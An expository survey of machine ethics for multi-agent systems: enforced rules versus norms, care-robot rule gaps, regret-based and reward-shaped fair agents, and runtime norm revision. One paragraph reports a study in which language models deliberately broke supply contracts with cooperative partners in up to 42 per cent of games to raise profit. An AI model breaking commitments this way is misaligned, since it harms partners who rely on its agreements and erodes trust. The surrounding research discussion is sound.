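The limiter works better as an enforced rule than as a norm because it can measure the load exactly, and an apology after an overload would not restore the power. The 14 kW limit is also a safety requirement, which makes it part of hard ethics. Enforcement suits such requirements when they apply to one machine that one owner controls.

Norms are more useful than enforced rules when good exceptions are hard to predict. Singh describes a researcher who has agreed not to publish joint results alone, but who discovers a severe algal bloom hidden under the surface of a bay and reports it to the press. The organisation that hears the complaint absolves her because she acted to protect public health. Chopra and Singh describe a nurse who gives a dying patient a controlled drug without the required prescription. He must still account for what he did, but he may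 earn praise instead of a penalty. An enforced rule would have stopped him from giving the drug unless its designers had foreseen the emergency and written an exception for it.

This is why Chopra and Singh separate accountability from punishment. If breaking the norm only led to a fine, the nurse could pay it and owe no explanation. An owner on the street could likewise overstate her need and treat the fine as the cost of a full battery.

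Norms have drawbacks too. Someone has to notice the breach, complain and judge the excuse, and a patient whose records are already on the internet gains little from a successful complaint. Singh suggests using software to control what happens inside the shared system, and prohibitions backed by sanctions for what people do outside it. For example, a data service can refuse a download to someone without permission, but it can't stop a permitted reader from posting the file on another website.

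Whether a norm belongs to hard or soft ethics doesn't always determine whether software can follow it reliably. The US rule on patients' consent is law, yet its exception for emergencies depends on circumstances that software may fail to recognise. One of the care robot's nine rules is not to encourage tired patients who prefer to exercise in silence. That preference belongs to soft ethics, but a robot can follow it reliably because the patient has stated it and nobody else is affected.

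Autili and colleagues argue that people's preferences change while a system runs, which is a problem for fixed rules. SLEEC@run.time partly addresses this by letting engineers replace the rules or adapt them to a user without rewriting the robot's other software, though the engineers still have to find out that a preference has changed.

A design can also enforce a norm while leaving room for justified breaches. In Chopra and Singh's example, a manufacturer installs a device that disables a car after an hour's driving without a safety certificate. The owner has the power to override it by declaring an emergency. The device prevents casual breaches, but an owner with an injured passenger can still reach a hospital and explain later.

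### Situations without a rule

The care robot's respectful region includes every situation in which no rule applies. De Sanctis and colleagues assume the rules are complete when they define this region, and they acknowledge that gaps could let the robot enter the disregarding region. The enforcer cannot detect when this happens, because a harmful situation that no rule covers does not trigger a response.

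A rule can also apply but leave out an important exception. At mealtimes, rule S5 has the robot remind a patient who isn't ready to eat. If she is asleep, it wakes her gently. If she is in the dreaming stage of sleep, it lets her sleep and informs a nurse. If she is also at risk of dangerously low blood sugar, it alerts the nurse. Since each exception depends on the ones before it, the blood sugar exception applies only while she is in the dreaming stage. Under S5, a patient who is awake and at the same risk just gets a reminder to eat, though the robot's other programming might handle this case.

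Random testing didn't reveal the gap, because the tests' expected answers came from the same rules. The software checks can find two rules that contradict each other, but they can't identify a concern that nobody raised. Townsend and colleagues don't think the rules can ever be completed. A rule that listed every possible exception would be too long to use, and they cite the philosopher John Horty's doubt that people could write such rules with confidence. Their method stops when the people consulted run out of concerns, so the choice of whom to consult partly determines what the robot will miss.

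Norms also have gaps. In Chopra and Singh's scheme for driverless cars, a manufacturer could listen to passengers' conversations to target advertisements without breaking any norm, although passengers value their privacy. As with the lender's loophole, the people affected can object and the parties can change the norms. If a robot lacks a rule, someone outside the control loop has to notice the harm first.

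### When two enforced systems meet

Suppose a patient wants privacy during her training, the room is at 27 °C, and she refuses to have the door open. One of the care robot's rules then requires it to close the door and alert a nurse. The building's climate system enforces a different rule, which is to open the doors of any room above 26 °C. The climate system opens the door, the robot closes it, and the climate system opens it again. Each system returns to its own respectful region by pushing the other into its critical region.

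Both systems could have passed every test, because the check for contradictory orders covers a single set of rules and De Sanctis and colleagues tested one robot at a time. If both owners agreed to share their rules, engineers could merge the two sets and run the check again. That would expose the conflict without deciding whether privacy or ventilation should take priority.

De Sanctis and colleagues suggest letting a robot and its user negotiate over an obligation. This would not help with the door, because the patient and the robot already agree. The robot would instead have to negotiate with the building. Autili and colleagues found that negotiation between systems over conflicting values had not yet been addressed.

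A norm could at least make someone responsible. If the building's manager promises a patient that doors will stay shut during private sessions, the patient can demand an explanation when one opens. The manager then has a reason to get an engineer to change the climate system's rule, but the door will keep opening until that happens.

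## Building agents that weigh other people's values

The climate system kept opening the patient's door because its rules gave no weight to her privacy. An agent that weighed her privacy might have cooled the room some other way. Researchers have built such agents in two main ways. Some agents calculate how each available action would affect everyone's values and pick a compromise. Others learn from rewards that depend partly on how other people fare. Both kinds still need common rules, since four chargers that all weigh other people's values can still start at once, but agents often have to act where no common rule exists.

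### Total regret and largest regret

*Elessar*, the framework behind Frank's location-sharing agent, takes the calculating approach. When Frank arrives somewhere, his agent lists the policies it could adopt, such as sharing his location with everyone or only with his mother. It then scores each policy against the values of each person present, one value at a time. Breaking a norm can lower a policy's scores, but the agent may still choose that policy.

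The agent then works out the regret for each value, which is how far a policy falls short of the best available score:

regret = w (f* − f) / (f* − f⁻)

Here *f* is the policy's score on that value, f* and f⁻ are the best and worst scores that any policy achieves on it, and *w* is the value's weight. The regret ranges from zero under the policy that serves the value best to *w* under the policy that serves it worst. If all the policies score the same on a value, that value has no effect.

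Ajmeri and colleagues combine the regrets with an existing method for decisions with several criteria, called VIKOR. It gives each policy three numbers:

- S is the sum of all the regrets. Choosing the lowest S maximises total utility.
- R is the largest single regret. Ajmeri and colleagues minimise it for the sake of fairness, citing Rawls and maximin.
- Q mixes the two.

Q = k (S − S*) / (S⁻ − S*) + (1 − k) (R − R*) / (R⁻ − R*)

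S* and R* are the lowest values among the policies, and S⁻ and R⁻ are the highest, so each fraction runs from 0 to 1. The parameter *k* sets the weight of the total relative to the largest regret. The agent adopts the policy with the lowest Q if its Q is lower than every other policy's by a set margin or if it ranks first on both S and R. Otherwise the agent may pick any policy whose Q is within that margin of the lowest.

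### Frank and Harold in Times Square

When Frank meets his uncle Harold in Times Square, his agent has three options: share their location with everyone, with the friends they have in common, or only with Frank's mother, Grace. Frank gives pleasure and recognition a weight of 2 each, and privacy and security a weight of 1 each. Harold gives privacy a weight of 4 and everything else a weight of 1. The options differ on only four of the eight values, with these regrets:

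| Share with | Frank's pleasure | Frank's recognition | Frank's security | Harold's privacy | S | R | Q (*k* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Grace only | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

Sharing with everyone has the lowest total regret, but almost all of it concerns Harold's privacy. If the agent tells only Grace, no single regret exceeds 2, so that option has the lowest Q and the agent chooses it. Telling only Grace also complies with Harold's ban on making his location public.

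### How firm the answer is

Ajmeri and colleagues assume *k* = 0.5 in this example and don't report what happens at other settings, but it can be calculated from their figures. (The calculations under this heading are not in the *Elessar* paper.) Q is 1 − *k* for sharing with everyone and *k*/3 for telling only Grace, so the two are equal at *k* = 0.75. Above that, the agent shares with everyone and breaks Harold's prohibition.

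The result also depends on how R is defined. R is the largest regret for a single value, but Frank loses on three values at once when the agent tells only Grace, and those regrets add up to 5. If R were the largest total regret for one person, it would be 4 for sharing with everyone, 4 for sharing with common friends and 5 for telling only Grace. Sharing with everyone would then be the best option at any *k* above zero. Scaling the weights so that both men have the same total doesn't change this.

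Whether a low R is fair in Rawls's sense therefore depends on whether regret is counted per person or per value. Maximin protects the worst-off person, who may not be the person with the largest single regret. There is a case for counting single values, because losing the one thing you care about most may be worse than losing three things you care about moderately. But that principle differs from maximin and needs its own defence.

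The option of telling common friends has the highest Q and will never win, but it also affects how the other two options compare, because it widens the scale on which the agent compares totals. Without it, Q would be 1 − *k* for telling everyone and *k* for telling only Grace, so the two would tie at *k* = 0.5. The method thus breaks one of Arrow's conditions, that the ranking of two options shouldn't depend on a third.

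### The experiment with 580 agents

Ajmeri and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on a survey of 58 university students, 81 per cent of them men. The students described their attitudes to privacy and chose who they would share their location with in eight situations, including a graduation ceremony, a hurricane and a visit to a drug rehabilitation centre. The simulation's 580 agents, ten for each student, moved at random between the eight places for 2,000 steps and met friends, relatives, co-workers and strangers. The researchers compared *Elessar* with three simpler strategies: following only the agent's own user, choosing the most restrictive policy, and choosing the policy most of the people present wanted.

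| Strategy | Average experience | Worst experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Elessar* | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Own user only | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Most restrictive | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Majority | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

"Worst experience" is the lowest utility any user got from each interaction, averaged over all interactions. "Fairness" is 1 divided by the gap between the best-off and worst-off users over a period. *Elessar* roughly halved the worst losses and also had the highest average. The most restrictive strategy came last on all three measures, probably because secrecy can also harm users. For example, one student caught in a hurricane with family would have wanted everyone to know where they were.

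This experiment partly answers the worry about units. Each user's experience was a weighted sum over all their values, so each score described a person's overall experience. Choosing by the largest single regret helped the worst-off people on average, though the Times Square figures show that it can fail in a particular case.

*Elessar* did not have the higher average in every simulated society. In one where most users were relaxed about privacy, majority voting had a slightly higher average than *Elessar* (1.387 against 1.383) but a worse low point (−0.921 against −0.667). When most people agree, a majority vote suits them but leaves the cautious minority worse off.

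No one used a real app in this study. The researchers set the utilities in advance and assumed that users are less satisfied the further the chosen policy is from the one they prefer. The agents also had access to their companions' preferences. In practice, Harold would have to disclose his attitude to privacy to his nephew's phone before it could protect him.

### Learning to help the worst-off

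An *Elessar* agent calculates each decision from scores that someone has supplied, and it doesn't learn from the results. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) presents agents called RAWL·E that do learn. They use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually favours the actions that have brought the highest rewards.

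The ethical part is an addition to that reward, a technique called reward shaping. If *r* is the ordinary reward for a task such as finding food, the agent learns from

r′ = r + F

where F depends on the well-being of the worst-off agent. F is positive if the agent's action raises that minimum, zero if the minimum stays the same, and negative if it falls. Woodgate and colleagues compare the positive reward to happiness from helping others and the negative one to guilt.

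In the experiments F was 0.4, 0 or −0.4. The rule was stricter than this formula because it penalized agents for failing to help as well as for doing harm. An agent also lost 0.4 if it could have raised the minimum but didn't.

In the main test, four agents live in a community garden. Each can pick berries only in its own allotment, and some allotments grow more than others. An agent can eat a berry, carry it or throw it to another agent. Its well-being is how long it could survive on its health and the berries in its bag. The comparison group used the same learning method without F. Both groups received a reward of 0.5 for throwing a berry to another agent. The researchers gave the RAWL·E agents 0.8 for picking or eating a berry and the comparison group 1, so that the RAWL·E agents would not simply collect more reward.

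With these numbers, a well-fed RAWL·E agent that could help a neighbour gets a higher reward for sharing a berry than for eating it, right from the start. It gets 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for throwing the berry to the worst-off neighbour, but only 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for eating it when it could have helped. A well-fed agent in the comparison group gets a reward of 1 for eating the berry and 0.5 for giving it away.

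Each agent also keeps a store of its behaviours, written as conditions and actions. A behaviour's "fitness" is the number of times the agent has used it, multiplied by the reward it brought and reduced with age. When the store is full, the agent deletes the least fit behaviours. A behaviour that at least 90 per cent of the agents have in common (all of them, since there are only four) enters a shared store of norms. One norm was for an agent to throw a berry if its own health was high, its supply of berries was medium and a neighbour's well-being was low.

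Such norms are common habits, not commitments, so a hungry agent can't hold a neighbour accountable for keeping its berries. The store also only records what the agents do, because they choose each action using learned estimates of reward. An engineer can still use it to see what the society has learned. In the allotments, sharing norms came into use an average of 42 times among RAWL·E agents and 26 times in the comparison group.

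### Results in the allotments

Woodgate and colleagues ran each society 2,000 times for up to 50 steps.

| Average result | Comparison group | RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Steps survived | 47.36 | 48.19 |

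Inequality halved and the lowest well-being rose by about half. There was no statistically significant difference in how many berries the worst-fed agent ate or in how many the whole group ate. Survival rose by a statistically significant but negligible amount. Results were similar in a second scenario, in which tall agents pick from trees and short ones from the ground, but total well-being rose less.

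The improvement in the lowest well-being is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers rewarded the agents for raising it. Total well-being also rose, and this is better evidence because F doesn't include the total. However, well-being counts berries in the bag, so a thrown berry improves the score as soon as it lands, before it is eaten. A hungry agent needs to eat, and the effect on eating is uncertain. The printed settings also seem to contain an error. An agent that starts with 5 units of health and loses 0.01 per step could not die within 50 steps, yet some societies died out earlier.

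Using this method outside a garden would raise two practical problems. First, every RAWL·E agent observes the well-being of every other agent, so chargers on the street would need data on the neighbours' battery levels. Second, F depends only on the worst-off individual. With four agents, throwing a berry often changes who that is or how they fare, but with a million drivers, hardly any single action would affect the worst-off one, so F would nearly always be zero.

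Reward shaping also raises an economic question. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) objects that the method often doesn't explain where the additional rewards come from and relies on the agents' innate disposition. A designer can simply add 0.4 to a simulated agent's reward when it shares. But when a real owner's charger gives way to others, her battery ends up less full, and the extra reward in the software doesn't compensate her.

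### Averaging several principles

A RAWL·E agent follows a single principle, but *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025) presents PriENE, a method that combines three. After each action, the agent checks three things: whether total well-being rose (utilitarianism), whether the lowest individual well-being rose (maximin), and whether people's well-being moved closer to the average (egalitarianism). Each check produces a positive, zero or negative sanction. The agent adds the average of the three sanctions to its ordinary reward, which represents self-interest.

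Suppose an agent could change the street's allocation from two thirds of a charge for everyone to half a charge each for A and B and a full charge each for C and D. The total would rise from 2.67 to 3, but the lowest share would fall from 0.67 to 0.5 and the shares would become unequal. If each sanction is worth 1, positive for the first change and negative for the other two, the average is (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or about −0.33, so the agent learns to avoid the move.

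Averaging has its own bias toward the distribution over the total, because two of the three sanctions, maximin and egalitarianism, concern the distribution and often agree. The sanctions also show only the direction of a change, so a tiny loss to the worst-off counts as much as a large gain in the total. Woodgate and Ajmeri mention other ways to combine the sanctions, such as making the result negative if any one of them is negative.

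To compare the principles, Woodgate and Ajmeri changed the garden so that each agent could collect berries of only one colour, with some colours more plentiful than others. They ran each kind of society 1,000 times, with up to 200 steps per run.

| What the agents follow | Gini index | Fewest berries | Total berries | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest only | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.12 | 95.08 |
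| Utilitarianism | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.14 | 100.55 |
| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.51 | 106.20 |
| Egalitarianism | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.82 | 94.83 |
| PriENE | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.64 | 106.85 |

PriENE had the lowest inequality and the longest survival, but it came second on both the worst-off agent's berries and the total. Woodgate (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, summarises this as higher fairness and sustainability than any single principle achieved. That is too strong, because the worst-off agent had more berries under egalitarianism. The figures are also preliminary averages without significance tests, so a gap such as 0.37 against 0.38 could be chance.

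Among the single-principle agents in the table, utilitarian agents did not produce the largest total, and maximin agents left the worst-off with barely more than selfish agents did. This is probably because the sanctions reward the immediate effect of each action, while the table shows what accumulates over a whole run. An engineer who puts a principle into the reward still has to check whether the society achieves the principle's goal.

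### Estimating how others are doing

All the agents described so far receive other people's preferences or well-being as data. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) removed part of this requirement. During training, their agents receive what the other agents observe and do, but not their rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its own experience, then applies the same method of prediction to the others' situations to estimate the reward it would have received in their place.

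The agents feed these estimates into a social term in their learning. One version is simple benevolence, which rewards an agent when the others' average outcome rises. Another is inequity aversion:

F = −[α Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) + β Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)] / (N − 1)

Here xᵢ is how well the agent is doing, xⱼ is its estimate of how well another agent is doing, and *N* is the number of agents. The first sum penalises being behind others, with weight α, and the second penalises being ahead, with weight β. An agent with 5 apples among four others with 1 apple each would lose 4β.

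One of the test games, Clean Up, has five agents that eat apples beside a river. The apples stop growing if the river gets too dirty, and cleaning it earns nothing. Benevolent agents that could see everyone's true rewards gathered the most apples, 1,530, but the poorest agent earned nothing and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents that used their own estimates of those rewards gathered about 12 per cent fewer apples, but each did about a fifth of the cleaning and got about a fifth of the apples.

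Inequity aversion can also be destructive, because agents can narrow the gap by making those ahead lose points, which leaves no one better off. In Commons Harvest, another of the games, an agent can give up 1 point to make another lose 50. Agents that saw the true rewards and disliked being behind either almost stopped harvesting or attacked one another, and the group's total fell to −1,935.

The estimates were good enough to sustain cooperation in all three games that Mohamed and colleagues tried. But when each agent could see only its own part of the map, cooperation among inequity-averse agents collapsed, although benevolent agents still cooperated. The method also works best when all the agents want the same things. In one test, two of the five agents in Clean Up valued an apple twice as much as the others did. The self-referenced agents still left the poorest agent better off than agents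 with access to the true rewards did, but no group accounted for the difference in values when dividing the apples.

That is a serious gap for an agent that has to weigh values. If Frank's agent judged Harold's situation by what Frank enjoys, it would estimate that Harold likes appearing in public posts. Such estimates can reduce the need to share data about hunger or battery levels, but an agent has to learn from Harold himself that he ranks privacy above pleasure.

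### Versions built on language models

Language models let agents receive preferences in ordinary words and discuss them. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes one assistant that serves several people, each with private information and a level of authority. The assistant should choose the action *a* that maximises

Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(a)

among the actions that the access rules permit, where Uᵢ is person *i*'s utility and wᵢ is that person's weight. This resembles the S half of *Elessar*. Nothing in the formula corresponds to R, so a large loss to one person can disappear in the sum unless a rule forbids it. The tests cover whether assistants follow explicit policies about whom to serve and what to disclose, and they leave the weighing of conflicting preferences to later work.

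*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) is closer to PriENE, but it gives different principles to different agents instead of averaging them within one agent. Its language-model agents draw opposing ethical frameworks from philosophical texts and deliberate about how to divide resources. No division satisfies every framework, and the paper concludes that alignment doesn't guarantee a fair result.

The underlying model may matter as much as the instructions. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) placed agents in a social dilemma and found that the models split into egoistic and altruistic types, whichever variation in wording was tested. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) also found systematic differences between models and warns that the choice of model can bias the norms of a whole society. Engineers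 therefore can't assume that an instruction such as "consider everyone's interests" will have the same effect after a change of model.

### Selfish agents among considerate ones

The simulated gardens contained only one kind of agent at a time. On a real street, some chargers would weigh other people's values and others would not. Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones, and consider this partly an unavoidable consequence of ethics.

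In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) studied mixed populations of learning agents using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each population had 16 agents of nine types, with eight of one type and one of each of the others. In every round, each agent saw the others' last moves and picked a partner.

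Populations of mostly utilitarian or kind agents reached about 70 per cent cooperation. But considerate agents generally earned less in the game than selfish or hostile ones, which defected against them.

Agents that followed a rule against betrayal earned the least. They lost 5 points of reward whenever they defected against a partner who had cooperated in the previous round. Tennant and colleagues intended this penalty to protect cooperators, but agents could avoid it most reliably by picking partners who had defected, whom the rule did not protect. The rule-followers learned to pick these partners but cooperated with them anyway, so the defectors took the 4 points.

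Considerate agents sometimes made selfish ones more cooperative. In a population where most agents wanted equal payoffs, selfish agents cooperated close to 40 per cent of the time, more than in other populations. But equal payoffs are a poor guide to welfare in this game, because two players who both defect also get equal payoffs. Mutual defection accounted for as much of that population's equality as mutual cooperation did.

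A dishonest user can exploit a considerate agent, without needing a selfish one, by exaggerating their preferences. Users gain more from exaggerating when the agent defers more to strong preferences. Suppose Frank told his agent that pleasure had a weight of 5 for him instead of 2. The largest regret from telling only Grace would then be 5, above Harold's 4 (this calculation is also not in the *Elessar* paper). Sharing with everyone would have the lowest total regret, and no option would have a lower R, so the agent would post Harold's location.

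Recent language models readily exploit cooperative partners. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) had models negotiate and carry out supply contracts with a cooperative reference agent. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol made more profit as suppliers than the reference agent did in that role, but they did so by breaking their contracts in up to 42 per cent of games. Easier terms didn't make the models more reliable. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 93.6 per cent of customer breaches and 55.6 per cent of supplier breaches as deliberate. The same models protected themselves well against a partner that defected immediately, retaliating in at least 89.5 per cent of the relevant games.

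One defence is to make an agent's consideration for others depend on how they behave. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a small language model that cooperated with copies of itself and with partners that always cooperated, but defected against a partner that always defected. Agents can also warn one another. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents spread gossip about an agent that always defected, and the group gradually stopped cooperating with it. With most of the models, two attackers that praised each other and slandered everyone else still did worse than the regular agents. Selfish agents were also penalised in *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), where they received the fewest messages and allocations from others.

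These defences work only if agents can recognise one another and are likely to meet again, as neighbours on a street do but strangers in Times Square mostly don't. Conditional consideration can also punish the wrong person. If B's charger cheats, withholding electricity from it leaves B's owner with an empty battery, even if the manufacturer wrote the software and she knew nothing about it.

Another defence is to change the agents' situation so that even a selfish agent benefits from cooperating. *CoopEval* (2026) tests such mechanisms, including a mediator, because prosocial instructions and moral fine-tuning work only if users or model providers choose to apply them. Ajmeri and colleagues likewise call for social sanctions alongside the agents' own ethics. If a charger loses its place in the queue for cheating, its owner has a reason to install a considerate one even if she doesn't care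 about the neighbours.

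## Revising norms and sanctions while the system runs

If a charger can be banned from the queue for cheating, someone has to decide how long the ban lasts. The right length may shift as households join, tariffs change or owners find new ways to cheat. Norm revision means changing norms or sanctions while the system is running, and it adds a second control loop around the whole society.

Suppose the electricity company runs this outer loop for a town with hundreds of streets like the one in the example. It monitors how many owners overstate their needs and how many cars are ready by morning. If too few are ready, it looks for the cause, proposes a change such as a longer ban, and applies it. It then checks the next month's figures to see whether the change helped. These are the steps of the MAPE-K loop, but the managed element now consists of people and their agents. The company can only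 change owners' incentives and wait for their response, because it cannot give them orders the way a manager can order a server to start.

### Tuning fines in simulated traffic

An early version of this loop came from work on electronic institutions, software environments that define what agents may do and what happens if they break the rules. In 2006, Bou, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar, in *Adaptation of Autonomic Electronic Institutions through norms and institutional agents*, proposed institutions that have their own goals and change their rules to meet them. Each goal is a limit on something the institution can measure, such as the number of collisions. The institution can observe agents' actions but not the reasons for them.

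They tested the idea on a simulated crossroads with ten cars and no signs or traffic lights. The two norms were to give way to cars on the right and to give way to oncoming cars when turning left. A car that broke a norm lost points if the police noticed. Each car started with 40 points, and the institution replaced any car that ran out. The institution could change the fine for each norm and the level of policing, from 0 to 1.

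The simulated drivers followed a simple rule. If the fine was above a threshold, the probability that they obeyed was 0.7 times the level of policing. Otherwise it was 0.5 times that level. Bou and colleagues tried five populations, with thresholds from 5 to 14 points. The institution didn't know the thresholds and had to find good settings by trial, using this score:

O = 0.4√f₁ + 0.4√f₂ + 0.1√f₃ + 0.1√f₄

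The four values of *f*, each at most 1, measure how well the institution meets its goals of few collisions, few offences, few expelled cars and little policing. Because of the square roots, improving a badly met goal raises the score more than improving a well met one by the same amount.

The search used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It started with 20 combinations of fines and policing, scored each one in five simulations, and produced the next 20 by mixing the settings of the best and making random changes. Each search ran for 50 generations, or 5,000 simulations. In 14 of 15 searches, both fines ended up above the drivers' threshold. In the other, which simulated the drivers who were hardest to deter, one fine ended up at 8 points, below their threshold of 14.

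The institution therefore found fines that worked, but the solutions weren't especially attractive. Policing settled at 93 per cent in 13 searches and 87 per cent in the other two, because the score gave little weight to the cost of policing. Even at 93 per cent, a car facing a high fine obeyed with a probability of only 0.93 × 0.7, or about 0.65. With the drivers who were easiest to deter, the three searches produced fines of 15, 12 and 7 points for failing to give way to the right, with nearly identical scores. A driver would notice the difference, because it takes three fines of 15 to use up 40 points but six fines of 7.

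A real traffic authority would also struggle to copy the method, because it can't try 1,000 versions of its rules on the public or easily count the offences its police miss, which the score included. The electronic institution learned its settings in advance for each population and did not adapt during operation. *Using Case-Based Reasoning in Autonomic Electronic Institutions*, a later paper by the same three researchers, proposes case-based reasoning for this, which finds the most similar past situation and adapts the solution that worked then.

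### Checking whether obedience helps

The institution at the crossroads treated every offence as a failure, even when it did no harm. *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) proposed a mechanism that revises norms when enforcing them appears ineffective. It uses a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of one thing depends on others, to estimate from observation how likely the system is to meet its objectives when agents obey or break each norm in each set of conditions.

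The three researchers later extended the mechanism to sanctions. If the system does better when agents obey a norm, the mechanism tries to reduce violations, usually by raising the sanction. If the system does better when agents break the norm, the mechanism tries to allow more violations. For example, a speed limit may help on a crowded road but only slow people down on an empty one.

The network can also estimate how large a change is needed. Let θ be the share of agents that break the norm and *t* the required probability of meeting the objectives. For a single norm, the change Δθ must satisfy

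P(success) + [P(success | broken) − P(success | obeyed)] × Δθ ≥ *t*

Suppose the system succeeds 80 per cent of the time when agents obey a speed limit and 30 per cent when they break it. If 40 per cent break it, the overall success rate is 60 per cent. To raise that to 75 per cent, the violation rate must change by Δθ = −0.15/0.5 = −0.3, from 40 to 10 per cent.

To choose a sanction that achieves this, the mechanism uses estimates of what agents would pay to break the norm. In one simulated population, a quarter of drivers would pay up to 2 units to speed, a quarter would pay up to 1, and half would pay nothing. A fine of 1 leaves at most 50 per cent willing to speed, a fine of 2 leaves 25 per cent, and a fine of 3 leaves none, so only a fine of 3 guarantees the required 10 per cent.

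The researchers tested six versions of the mechanism on a simulated ring road, with norms on speed and on the distance between cars. The objectives were short trips and few halted cars. With four possible sanctions for each norm and two sets of traffic conditions, there were 256 combinations. In the hardest of 12 test cases, only three combinations met the objectives. The version that calculated the changes to both norms together found one after about 12 revisions on average, while the other five took between 20 and 52. Trying combinations at random without repeats would take about 64, only modestly more than the slowest version.

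These results depend on preferences being estimated accurately and staying the same throughout. The network also learns from correlations, so if drivers slow down in fog and fog causes jams, obeying the speed limit may appear to cause jams. Twelve revisions take little time in a simulation, but they would take a year at a company that revised its sanctions once a month.

### Rewriting a norm from recorded trips

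It is hard to know how large a sanction people would accept to break a rule. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that does not need this information and revises the content of the norm instead of the sanction. The method starts from recordings of what agents did. A person or program outside the method labels each recording as good or bad for the system's objectives. Agents break the ideal norm in every bad recording and in no good one.

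The objectives and the norm can use entirely different terms. In the main example, vehicles travel along ten kilometres of motorway. A trip is good if it takes less than 450 seconds and the vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions never reach 100 grams per second. The norm concerns only speed, such as a ban on cars exceeding 70 km/h between kilometres 2 and 7. It has three parts, and the method can make each part weaker or stronger:

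| Part of the norm | Original | Weaker | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it starts to apply | Cars reaching kilometre 2 | Cars reaching kilometre 3 | Cars and lorries reaching kilometre 2 |
| What it forbids | Over 70 km/h | Over 80 km/h | Over 60 km/h |
| When it ends | Kilometre 7 | Kilometre 5 | Kilometre 9 |

Finding the ideal norm can be extremely hard. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021), in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed norm quickly, but a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a huge class of other hard problems. Their proof translates a standard logic puzzle into recordings. The puzzle asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses. Choosing a value becomes choosing which of two states ends the prohibition, and each clause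 becomes a good recording that must pass through one of the chosen states before it reaches the forbidden one. A method that always found the norm quickly would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

The same paper proves that finding the smallest change that corrects an existing norm is also NP-complete. Small changes matter because people may already accept the current norm. Sometimes no ideal norm exists. For example, no norm of this type can separate a good recording from a bad one that differs only in staying in its first state for one step longer.

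The 2022 method therefore aims to improve a norm, not perfect it. It generates a limited number of revisions from conditions that appear in the recordings, then picks the one that classifies the largest share of recordings correctly. In 100 simulations of 1,500 vehicles each, the original norms classified an average of 54 per cent of recordings correctly. Weakening the norms raised the average to 56 per cent, strengthening them raised it to 75 per cent, and allowing any mixture of changes raised it to 78 per cent.

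The original norms were easy to improve on because the researchers had picked them at random and most were too lenient. About 52.5 per cent of trips were good, so a norm that permitted every trip would have been nearly as accurate as the originals. Most of the gain came from catching more bad trips. The share of all trips that were bad but permitted fell from 44 to 18 per cent, while the share that were good but prohibited rose from 3 to 4 per cent. Accuracy counts these two errors equally, though a driver punished for a harmless trip might consider the second error worse. Dell'Anna and colleagues allow for other measures, and choosing one is partly a moral decision.

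A more serious problem appeared when they tested the revised norms on trips from a simulation with no norm in force. Accuracy fell from 78 to 59 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the original norms. The revised norms partly reflected how people drove under the old norm. A new norm changes how people drive, so the recordings used to create it start to go out of date as soon as it takes effect. The tests measured only how well the norms sorted recorded trips, not whether enforcing the revised norms improved emissions or travel times.

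Revising several norms separately has the same problem as testing parts separately. Two norms can each become more accurate while the number of trips that both classify correctly falls. When Dell'Anna and colleagues chose revised speed and distance norms as a pair, both norms correctly permitted an average of 695 good trips per simulation, compared with 641 when they chose the norms separately.

### Norms that arise from below

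In all these methods, a central body changes the rules. Norms can also emerge from the agents' own behaviour, as the sharing habits did among the RAWL·E agents. In *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2022) studied norms that arise among agents with simulated guilt over inequity.

A simplified calculation for the street shows how guilt could create a norm. Suppose A's charger has a place for all three cheap hours and D's car, which needs only one hour, has none. If A's charger keeps all three hours, A gets a full charge and D gets nothing. If it gives one up, A gets two thirds of a charge and D gets everything it needs. Let *g* be the guilt subtracted from the charger's payoff when A is one full charge ahead of a neighbour. Keeping all three hours is worth 1 − *g* and giving one up is worth 2/3, so the charger gives one up if *g* is above one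 third. If *g* is that high for most chargers, letting small users go first becomes the custom on the street without anyone writing it down.

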